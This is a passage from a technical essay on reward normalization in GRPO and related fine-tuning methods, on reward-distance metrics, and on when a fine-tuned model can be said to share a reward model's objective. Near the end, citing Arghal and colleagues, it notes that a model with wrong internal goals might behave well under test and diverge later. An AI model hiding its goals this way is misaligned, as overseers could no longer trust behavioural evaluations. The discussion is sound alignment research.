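| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

With the usual KL penalty, the balance point can disappear. For example, when β = 1 and the pass rate starts at 0.5, a rise in the pass rate reduces the spread of the rewards, which weakens the penalty and raises the pass rate further until it reaches 1. With the same β and a starting pass rate of 0.1, training settles at 0.45. This second case also has an unstable balance point at 0.97, above which the pass rate would rise to 1. Vojnovic and Yun also find that the stationary policy need not be unique with this penalty.

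For GRPO's own penalty, they prove that the better answer ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). This is 0.998 at β = 0.04, the default they cite from a popular training library. The bound holds however rare the better answer was under the reference, provided its probability was not zero. It describes a stationary policy. Training may not reach one, because a model that never samples the better answer never receives an advantage for it.

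In a group of two, the standard deviation of the rewards is half the distance between them, so the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. Any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards leaves these advantages unchanged. In larger groups, the advantages still depend on the ratios between reward differences.

### Variants that drop the division

Several recent variants of GRPO subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. The best known, Dr. GRPO (2025), drops the division on the grounds that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Vojnovic and Yun show that without the division, the expected objective is the ordinary expected reward up to a constant and a factor of 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. Combined with a corrected KL penalty, this is close to the usual regularized objective, so the scale of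 the reward and the choice of β matter again.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact effect on weights for binary rewards and large groups. GRPO divides the gradient of the pass rate p by √(p(1 − p)), which gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Without a penalty, GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of this function over prompts, while Dr. GRPO performs it on the average pass rate. Under GRPO, an extra percentage point counts about five times as much at a pass rate of 0.01 as at 0.5.

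*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, overstates the problem when it says that GRPO "nearly whispers" about contested prompts. In a group of eight with seven correct answers, the single wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, compared with ±1 for each answer in an even split. But the absolute advantages sum to 5.3 across the group, compared with 8 for the even split. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. Contested prompts produce the largest total either way, and the division only reduces the ratio between these two totals from about 2.3 to 1.5.

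For rewards that are not binary, the division can also change the direction of learning within a single prompt. *GradAlign* (2026) proves this with a policy that chooses uniformly among three actions and groups of two. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 10, the middle action is below the average of 3.67, so the true gradient lowers its probability. But in pairwise comparisons its reward is higher than one action's and lower than the other's, so GRPO's expected update leaves its probability unchanged.

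*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) adds evidence from trained models, using a reward with a bonus for diverse answers. The division moved the predicted balance between two answers by as much as 0.19. Policies with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predictions at group sizes of four and eight. The paper omits the division when computing advantages for all its methods.

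DAPO, another widely used variant from 2025, still divides by the spread of rewards within each group, but discards groups whose responses all succeed or all fail. C-GRPO and Tamber et al. divide by the spread across the batch instead.

### Methods that use only the ranking

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. A response with reward r is returned when all n samples score at most r and at least one scores exactly r. In the A-B-C example with n = 4, the result is A with probability 0.70⁴ ≈ 0.24. It is A or B with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, so the probability of B is 0.57 and that of C is 0.19.

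This calculation depends only on the order of the rewards, so rewards of 0, 1 and 1000 give the same probabilities as 0, 1 and 2. Applying a different strictly increasing transformation to each prompt's rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. The KL divergence from the reference also has an upper bound that does not depend on the rewards. Let u be the fraction of reference samples that a given sample beats on reward, with ties broken at random. Under the reference, u is uniform on [0, 1]. Best-of-n gives it the density nuⁿ⁻¹, whose divergence from the uniform density is log n − (n − 1)/n. Combining samples that are the same response can only lower this divergence. For n = 4 the bound is 0.64 nats, and the divergence in the example is 0.46 nats.

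Ignoring magnitudes lowers expected reward only slightly here, from 0.99 for the best policy with the same divergence to 0.95 for best-of-4. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1000, the loss would be much larger, because best-of-4 would still return C only 19% of the time.

A quantilizer also ranks responses by reward, but it samples from the reference restricted to the top fraction q of its probability. With q = 0.25, that top quarter contains all of C's 0.05 and 0.20 of B's 0.25, so the quantilizer gives C with probability 0.20 and B with probability 0.80. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. The expected harm that the reward doesn't measure is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's, as long as that harm is never negative.

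Objectives based on win rates replace the reward of a response with the probability that it beats another response, sampled from either the reference policy or the policy being trained. Nash learning from human feedback uses the policy being trained, and its goal is a policy that no other policy can beat on average, after a KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO with groups of two has the same reward term, up to constants.

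If the response with the higher reward always wins, win rates stay the same under any increasing transformation of the reward. But if wins follow the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the rewards raises a win rate from 73% to 88%. Win rates then carry some information about strength of preference, because judges agree more often when the preference is stronger.

### The cost of discarding scale

A method that ignores reward scale separately for each prompt responds to a reward difference of 0.001 as strongly as to a difference of 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and β = 0.04. With raw rewards and the usual KL penalty, a difference of 0.001 makes the better answer 1.025 times as likely as the other. GRPO's stationary policy gives the better answer a probability of at least 0.998. The continuity theorem implies that every rule that ignores scale and still responds to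 rewards must be discontinuous somewhere, and these methods are discontinuous where all rewards for a prompt are equal.

Small differences in reward are often noise. If the true qualities of the responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.001 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, then 99% of the reward variance is error. These errors would normally produce small updates, but dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the updates as large as those for a prompt on which the reward model is right. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable and harms when they are noisy and close together. Removing it improved both win rates and the diversity of responses when the scores came from a learned reward model, but made little difference when rewards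 were sparse and free of noise.

Discarding reward magnitudes can harm training even when the average reward is exactly right. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied models that predict the probability of uncertain events and receive as reward the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Honest predictions earn the highest average reward, but models trained with GRPO became overconfident. They stayed calibrated when GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards was removed.

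Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and a group contains the predictions 0.8 and 0.9. If the event occurs, 0.9 scores higher by 0.12. If it does not, 0.9 scores lower by 0.69. The average difference is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ −0.04, so the honest prediction of 0.8 is better. Dividing by the spread of the group's scores makes the two differences the same size, so 0.9 does better on average because it scores higher 80% of the time.

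### The case for dividing

Defenders of the division treat it as a way to choose step sizes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that updates become too aggressive when advantages are very large and vanish when they are very small. It adds that normalization changes the exact gradient direction but often helps in practice.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that, for binary rewards, the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to the variance of its reward. When the variance is small, a longer step is therefore safe, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the step. The division improves their convergence bound if the standard deviation within prompts averages less than 0.4 over training. A prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4 when its pass rate is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The proof assumes exact gradients,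 one correct answer per question and prompts whose gradients do not interfere with each other.

In their experiments on mathematics problems, models with 1.5 billion parameters did better with the division than with no normalization or a single global normalization, but the differences were not statistically significant at 7 billion.

This defence is sound for the case it covers, but the main objection doesn't apply to that case. With binary rewards, right and wrong answers always differ by 1, so a small spread means that a prompt is very easy or very hard, never that the difference between answers is unimportant. Ge and colleagues also train without a KL penalty, so dividing by the spread cannot shift a balance between reward and divergence. With graded rewards and a penalty, a small spread may mean that the responses are about equally good, and dividing by it then produces a larger update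 for a difference that hardly matters.

*GDPO* (2026) gives a different reason for caution about removing the division. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. After training with GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the correct format. Without the division, 0% did on average over five runs, although accuracy was nearly the same (29.3%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO). Their method, which normalizes each reward separately, reached 81% correct format and 32.8% accuracy. Some normalization is useful when rewards have different scales, but it can apply to each reward rather than to each prompt's total.

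Direct comparisons do not settle whether the division helps. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five tasks with no KL penalty. The division raised scores by 4 to 6 points in chemistry, biology and tool use and lowered them by about 4 points in physics and materials science. The average score was 65.8% with the division and 64.6% without it, which they take as support for the division. This evidence is weak because the division helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and the test sets had only 50 to 210 questions.

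Many implementations already contain a compromise, because they divide by σ + ε to avoid dividing by zero. The constant ε is usually tiny. If it were 0.01, a group with a spread of 0.001 would have advantages about a tenth of their usual size, while a group with a spread of 1 would hardly change. Choosing ε near the size of the reward model's errors would limit the amplification of noise, but this setting would again depend on the reward's units.

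The table compares the methods as applied to exact solutions or, for the adaptive ones, after the temperature has adjusted. "Increasing" means strictly increasing.

| Method | Changes of reward that it ignores | What still affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with fixed β; GRPO without the division | a constant for each prompt | the size of differences relative to β |
| Average KL budget; adaptive KL control | a constant for each prompt and one positive factor for all | relative differences within and between prompts |
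| Entropy target | positive scaling, potential shaping, successor redistribution | relative differences in value |
| KL budget per prompt | a separate constant and positive factor for each prompt | ratios of differences within a prompt |
| Standardization over a dataset | one constant and one positive factor for all prompts | relative differences, including those between prompt averages |
| GRPO, groups of three or more | a separate constant and positive factor for each prompt | ratios of differences within a group |
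| GRPO, groups of two | any increasing transformation, separately for each prompt | the order of responses |
| Best-of-n; quantilizers | any increasing transformation, separately for each prompt | the order of responses |
| Win rates | the same, if the higher reward always wins | the order of responses, or how often each one wins |

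## What it takes to say that a fine-tuned model shares a reward model's objective

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty seems to pass the reward model's objective on to the language model. The argument has three premises:

1. Training reaches the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty.
2. The implicit reward of that policy equals the reward model's score, up to a constant for each prompt.
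3. Rewards in one equivalence class are one objective.

If all three assumptions hold, the fine-tuned model shares the reward model's objective, provided that a model's implicit reward is its objective. This fourth assumption usually goes unstated, and it is the most doubtful.

### Training that stops short of the optimum

Real models can end up far from the optimum, as the low ranking accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured suggest.

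A defender can reply that a near miss still gives nearly the same objective. This reply is partly right. Suppose training ends at a policy π instead of π*. The error in its implicit reward for a response y is then

β log( π(y|x) / π*(y|x) ),

and the average of this error over the model's own responses is β KL(π ‖ π*). As shown earlier, that is also the amount by which π falls short of the best regularized value. So if a model comes within 0.01 of the best value, its implicit reward is too high by 0.01 on average for the responses it gives. (Positive and negative errors partly cancel in this average. At β = 1, the average size of the error is at most about 0.15.)

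Errors on rare responses can be much larger. Suppose π* gives some response a probability of 0.001, but the model gives it 0.00001 and spreads the difference over the other responses in proportion to their probabilities. At β = 1, the regularized value falls by only 0.0009, yet the implicit reward of the rare response is too low by log 100, or about 4.6. Near-optimal training is therefore evidence that the model shares the objective for the kinds of response it usually gives, but it is little evidence that the model shares it for responses it has learned to avoid.

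The premise also assumes training with a fixed KL penalty. GRPO converges to policies of a different form, and a model trained without a penalty has no β for computing an implicit reward.

### What the constant for each prompt hides

If training does reach the optimum, the second premise follows by algebra. Developers who set β and kept the reference model can compute the implicit reward correctly. An observer with the wrong reference or the wrong β will compute the wrong one, which limits what outsiders can check but does not affect whether the premise is true.

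The constant β log Z(x) is a more interesting problem. Suppose a reward model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2 to the responses to one prompt, and 10, 11 and 12 to the responses to another. If the reference probabilities are the same for both prompts, the implicit rewards are too. The fine-tuned model therefore contains no information about the 10-point difference between the prompts.

Nothing is lost for a reward model learned from comparisons, because people compared responses to the same prompt, which left the overall level of the scores for each prompt arbitrary. But some scores have an absolute meaning, such as the share of tests that a program passes. If every program for one task passes at least 80% of its tests and every program for another passes at most 20%, the implicit reward doesn't preserve that difference between the tasks.

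### One equivalence class for each purpose

The third premise is incomplete because Skalse and colleagues define equivalence relative to some object computed from the reward. The rewards r and 10r are the same objective if that object is the ordering of policies by expected reward, but different objectives if it is the best policy at a fixed β.

The argument that the fine-tuned model shares the reward model's objective can still hold despite this. It requires only that two rewards count as the same objective when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This is true for single responses under either standard, but not always in a dialogue.

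The ambiguity causes more serious errors when people infer shared behaviour from a shared objective than when they infer the reverse. In the A-B-C example at β = 1, multiplying the rewards by 10 raises the probability of C under the best policy from 0.21 to 0.9998. The original and multiplied rewards are "the same objective" in ordinary decision theory, but the two models optimized for them would behave very differently.

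### Six criteria and four cases

The claim that a fine-tuned model shares a reward model's objective has at least six precise versions. It could require the same top response, or the same ranking of all responses by probability. It could require the same implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt, or up to a constant and a positive factor. It could also require the same policy for a stated β and reference. The most demanding version requires the same behaviour when prompts, β or the reference change.

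The A-B-C example provides four cases on which to try them. In what follows, r stands for the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

When r and 10r are both used at β = 1, the likeliest response changes from A to C and the whole ranking by probability reverses. The implicit rewards differ by a factor of 10, so they agree only up to scale. (With a uniform reference, the top response and the ranking would have stayed the same.)

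Optimizing r at temperature β = 1 and 10r at β = 10 gives identical policies. If each model's implicit reward is computed with its own β, the two rewards still differ by a factor of 10. Changing the prompts or the reference model affects both policies equally, as long as the two rewards remain proportional. Changing the temperatures affects both equally only if they change by the same factor. If both are set to 1, the policies generally differ, because r and 10r are then optimized at the same temperature.

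Different references can also produce the same policy. As shown earlier, the original reference with r and a uniform reference with rewards of 0, −0.03 and −0.64 give the same policy at β = 1. In general, two set-ups give the same policy exactly when their values of r/β + log π_ref differ by a constant for each prompt. Halving β in both set-ups makes their policies differ, with the probability of C rising to 0.52 under the original reference and falling to 0.13 under the uniform one.

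The last case compares a model with its own reward model. The policy (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) gives A most often, even though A has the lowest reward and the policy is the best one for r at β = 1.

| What has to match | r and 10r, both at β = 1 | r at β = 1, 10r at β = 10 | One policy, two references | Likeliest response has the lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top response | no | yes | yes | no |
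| Ranking by probability | no | yes | yes | no |
| Implicit reward, up to a constant | no | no | no | yes |
| Implicit reward, up to a constant and a positive factor | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Policy, with β and reference stated | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Behaviour after a change of prompts, β or reference | no | yes, if both temperatures change by the same factor | no | yes for β and reference; new prompts need a test |

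The two probability-based criteria are poor tests of whether the models share an objective, because a perfectly optimized model fails them. Matching the policy alone is too lenient, since two rewards can pass while disagreeing about which response is best. Matching the implicit reward up to a constant is too strict when the rewards differ only in units, and allowing any positive factor is too lenient for predicting behaviour at a fixed β.

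The clearest claim specifies the reward, the KL coefficient and the reference model, as in "this model is the best policy for r, at β = 1, relative to this reference." A reader can then convert the reward's units and work out what should happen if one of the three changes.

### Distances between rewards that ignore scale

Researchers have also built measures for comparing reward functions that deliberately treat r and 10r as identical. Gleave and colleagues proposed one in 2020, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) explains how EPIC works and where it falls short.

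EPIC first adjusts each reward so that all of its potential-shaped versions become identical. To R(s, a, s′) it adds the average of

γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′),

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently at random. If the reward contains a potential, these terms cancel it. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over random transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). A positive factor does not affect a correlation, so r and 10r have a distance of 0. The distance between r and −r is 1.

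For a single prompt with equally weighted responses, ρ is the correlation between the two lists of scores. The rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, −0.03, −0.64) gave the same policy from two different references, but their correlation is −0.89 and their distance is 0.97. Two models that behave identically can therefore have almost opposite rewards by this measure.

EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so it does not treat rewards that differ only by successor redistribution as equivalent. It guarantees a limit on the expected reward lost by optimizing one reward in place of the other, but this limit is weak because it grows with the size of the rewards. Shaping with a large potential can make the rewards huge without changing the gap between the best and worst policies.

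STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison) remove shaping, redistribution and scale in turn. One way to do the first two is to replace the reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ],

where V is the value function of any fixed policy. For the courier from the first section and the policy "always ride", the depot has a value of 8 and the bridge 10. Riding on becomes 0 in both places. Waiting becomes 0 − 8 + 7.2 = −0.8 at the depot and 0 − 10 + 9 = −1 at the bridge. The shaped version of the courier's reward has values of 5 and 0 in these states, but it leads to the same four numbers. Doubling the rewards doubles all four, and dividing them by the largest absolute value removes the factor. What remains is to measure an ordinary distance between the results.

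A STARC distance between two rewards, R₁ and R₂, is zero exactly when they order all policies the same way by expected reward. The distance also bounds the worst-case loss from above and below. When someone switches to a policy that is at least as good under R₂, the expected reward lost under R₁, as a fraction of the gap between R₁'s best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such switch, this fraction is also at least another constant times the distance.

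Skalse, Farnik and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks. Distance correlated with actual loss at 0.856 for a STARC metric and 0.778 for EPIC with the same norms. Distance is harder to estimate in continuous environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and its own shaped copy was about 0.90 when it should have been 0, although the estimates still put the alternative rewards in the expected order.

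These distances measure how badly optimizing the expected value of one reward can turn out under another. They don't apply to training with a fixed penalty. The distance between r and 10r is zero, but at β = 1 the best policy for 10r has a regularized value of −0.99 under r, while the best policy for r has a value of 0.56.

Without the division, the measure does suit a fixed temperature. Two rewards then have distance zero exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution, which is the condition for having the same soft-optimal policy.

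### Fitting the temperature to the behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness, which compares a policy with a reward, whereas EPIC and STARC compare two rewards. For each achievable level of expected reward, they take the most random policy that reaches it. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies at all temperatures, including negative ones, at which a policy seeks low reward. They then pick the temperature whose policy best predicts the observed choices. The score is the average log-probability that this policy gives to those choices, minus the average under uniform guessing.

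In their example, a mouse walks towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting soft-optimal policy also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, at a temperature of about 1.44. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the score is the difference, 0.19. Doubling the rewards doubles the fitted temperature and leaves the score unchanged. If the temperature were fixed at 1, doubling the rewards would lower the average log-probability from −0.53 to −0.82, and the mouse would seem less interested in cheese only because the units changed.

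Multiplying the reward by a negative number doesn't change the score either. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance, but they don't do this, for simplicity.

The uniform baseline gives misleading results for models trained with a KL penalty. In the A-B-C example, the policy (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) has an expected reward of 0.81, while a uniform policy would earn 1. The best-fitting temperature is therefore negative and the score is 0.03, so a model that optimizes r perfectly appears to weakly minimize it. Replacing the uniform policy with the reference throughout fixes this. The fitted temperature is then 1, and the score is the model's KL divergence from the reference, 0.25 nats.

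The score measures how much evidence a policy's behaviour provides that the policy is directed at r, or against it, at some temperature. Because the temperature is not fixed, the score cannot be used to distinguish training on r from training on 10r.

### Whether the attribution is empty

Every policy that gives all responses a positive probability is optimal for some reward, so the statement "this model is optimizing a reward" may have no content. MacDermott and colleagues face the same problem. If the reward can be any function of the actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they consider it uninformative to score a language model on the text it outputs.

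*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a related problem about people. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If the planner is unknown, any reward fits the person's behaviour, however many environments we observe, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

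One would hope that a preference for simple explanations rules out the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, because some of the absurd pairs are very simple. Their paper treats deterministic policies, but each of its examples has a counterpart in fine-tuning, where β and the reference take the planner's place:

| Planner and reward that fit any behaviour | Counterpart for a fine-tuned model |
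|---|---|
| A planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy; zero reward | The model as its own reference; zero reward |
| A planner that maximizes immediate reward; 1 point for each action the policy takes | A uniform reference; reward β log π |
| Any planner and reward that fit, with both signs reversed | Reward −r at temperature −β |

The first two take little more to describe than the policy itself. The third is about as simple as the pair it reverses, so comparing their simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its negative.

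Armstrong and Mindermann add that the correct description of a human is more complex than the absurd ones. This part of the argument is weaker. They give good reasons to think that human biases are complicated, but the shortest description of a person's behaviour is also very complicated, and they offer only a conjecture that the correct description is longer. The problem of reversed signs remains whether or not the conjecture is true.

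How far this applies to a fine-tuned model depends on where the reward comes from. An implicit reward computed from the model fits by construction. A reward model exists before the language model's training begins, so it can fail to fit. With the reference and r given, β is the only free number, and most policies are not optimal for any value of it. For example, suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Its log-ratio to the reference rises by 2.13 from A to B and by 0.51 from B to C. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 require equal steps, so this model is not optimal for r at any β. If a single β fitted thousands of responses, that would be strong evidence that the policy has the form the theory predicts.

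The simplicity of the reward also matters. Suppose the reward is a short program that checks whether an answer is correct. The reference, this program and β together describe the fine-tuned model far more briefly than a list of its probabilities would. For a model with random weights, the implicit reward takes about as long to describe as the model itself. We still need the training records to identify the right reference, since simplicity isn't enough. No such records exist for people, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring human preferences requires assumptions that can't be derived from observation alone.

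A fit is also weaker evidence of a shared objective if many policies would have fitted. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region of a small grid world from one square to four along each of two edges. As the region grew, the optimal policy's score with respect to the true reward fell, because a policy could more easily do well by accident.

### Predictions under changed conditions

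The other reply to the charge that such attributions are empty is that a correct one predicts what will happen when something changes. For the policy that fits two references, retraining at half the temperature would show which description is right, because the two descriptions predict very different probabilities for C.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not block this reply, even though it holds however many environments one observes. They assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy, so there is nothing left to predict. Someone who evaluates a language model has seen its responses to only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. A list of those responses gives no prediction for the next prompt, while r, β and the reference give a precise one.

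Such predictions can fail. Implicit rewards often rank new wordings less accurately than explicit reward models trained on the same comparisons. A model may therefore share the reward model's objective on the training prompts but not elsewhere, which is why the last entry in the table of cases requires a test.

Failed predictions can be hard to interpret. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if they differ in the first step and then spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that a true goal should predict behaviour well across such shifts, and a spurious one only under the original conditions, but they leave developing that test to future work.

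### Describing a model and explaining it

A reward may predict a model's behaviour perfectly but play no part in how the model produces it. A lookup table that stores the probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 for one prompt is the best policy for r on that prompt, but it computes no reward. Conversely, a system can represent a goal but lack the skill to reach it.

Whether the difference matters depends partly on what one thinks a goal is. MacDermott and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. On that view, a reward that keeps predicting a model's behaviour under new conditions is the model's objective, and we don't need to find anything further inside the model. Others say that a goal must play a part in the process that produces the behaviour.

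The standard also depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate observe that an inferred reward used to imitate a demonstrator only has to work, but one used to understand the demonstrator has to capture their actual intentions.

The stronger claim matters in practice. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with the wrong internal goals could still behave well when doing so serves those goals. Its behaviour in tests would then match the intended reward, but could stop matching once circumstances changed. They also point out that behavioural tests can make a lack of ability look like a lack of goals.

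Their own study combines both kinds of evidence. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, find its way to a goal square on fully visible grids with 7 to 15 squares per side. It made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect of a goal-directed system.

When the grid contained a key but no door, the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without the key. A reward fitted to this behaviour would give the key some value, but the behaviour doesn't show whether the key is a goal for the model, a means of opening an expected door, or merely a distraction.

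Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Before the model reasoned in text, its activations contained more information about the layout and later moves. Afterwards, they were focused on the next move.

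This is better evidence of a represented goal than behaviour alone could give, but it comes from one model and one kind of task, and the goal was a square named in the prompt. A successful probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. For a reward model, the corresponding test would be to find something inside the fine-tuned model that tracks r, alter it, and check whether the response probabilities change as r, β and the reference imply they should.
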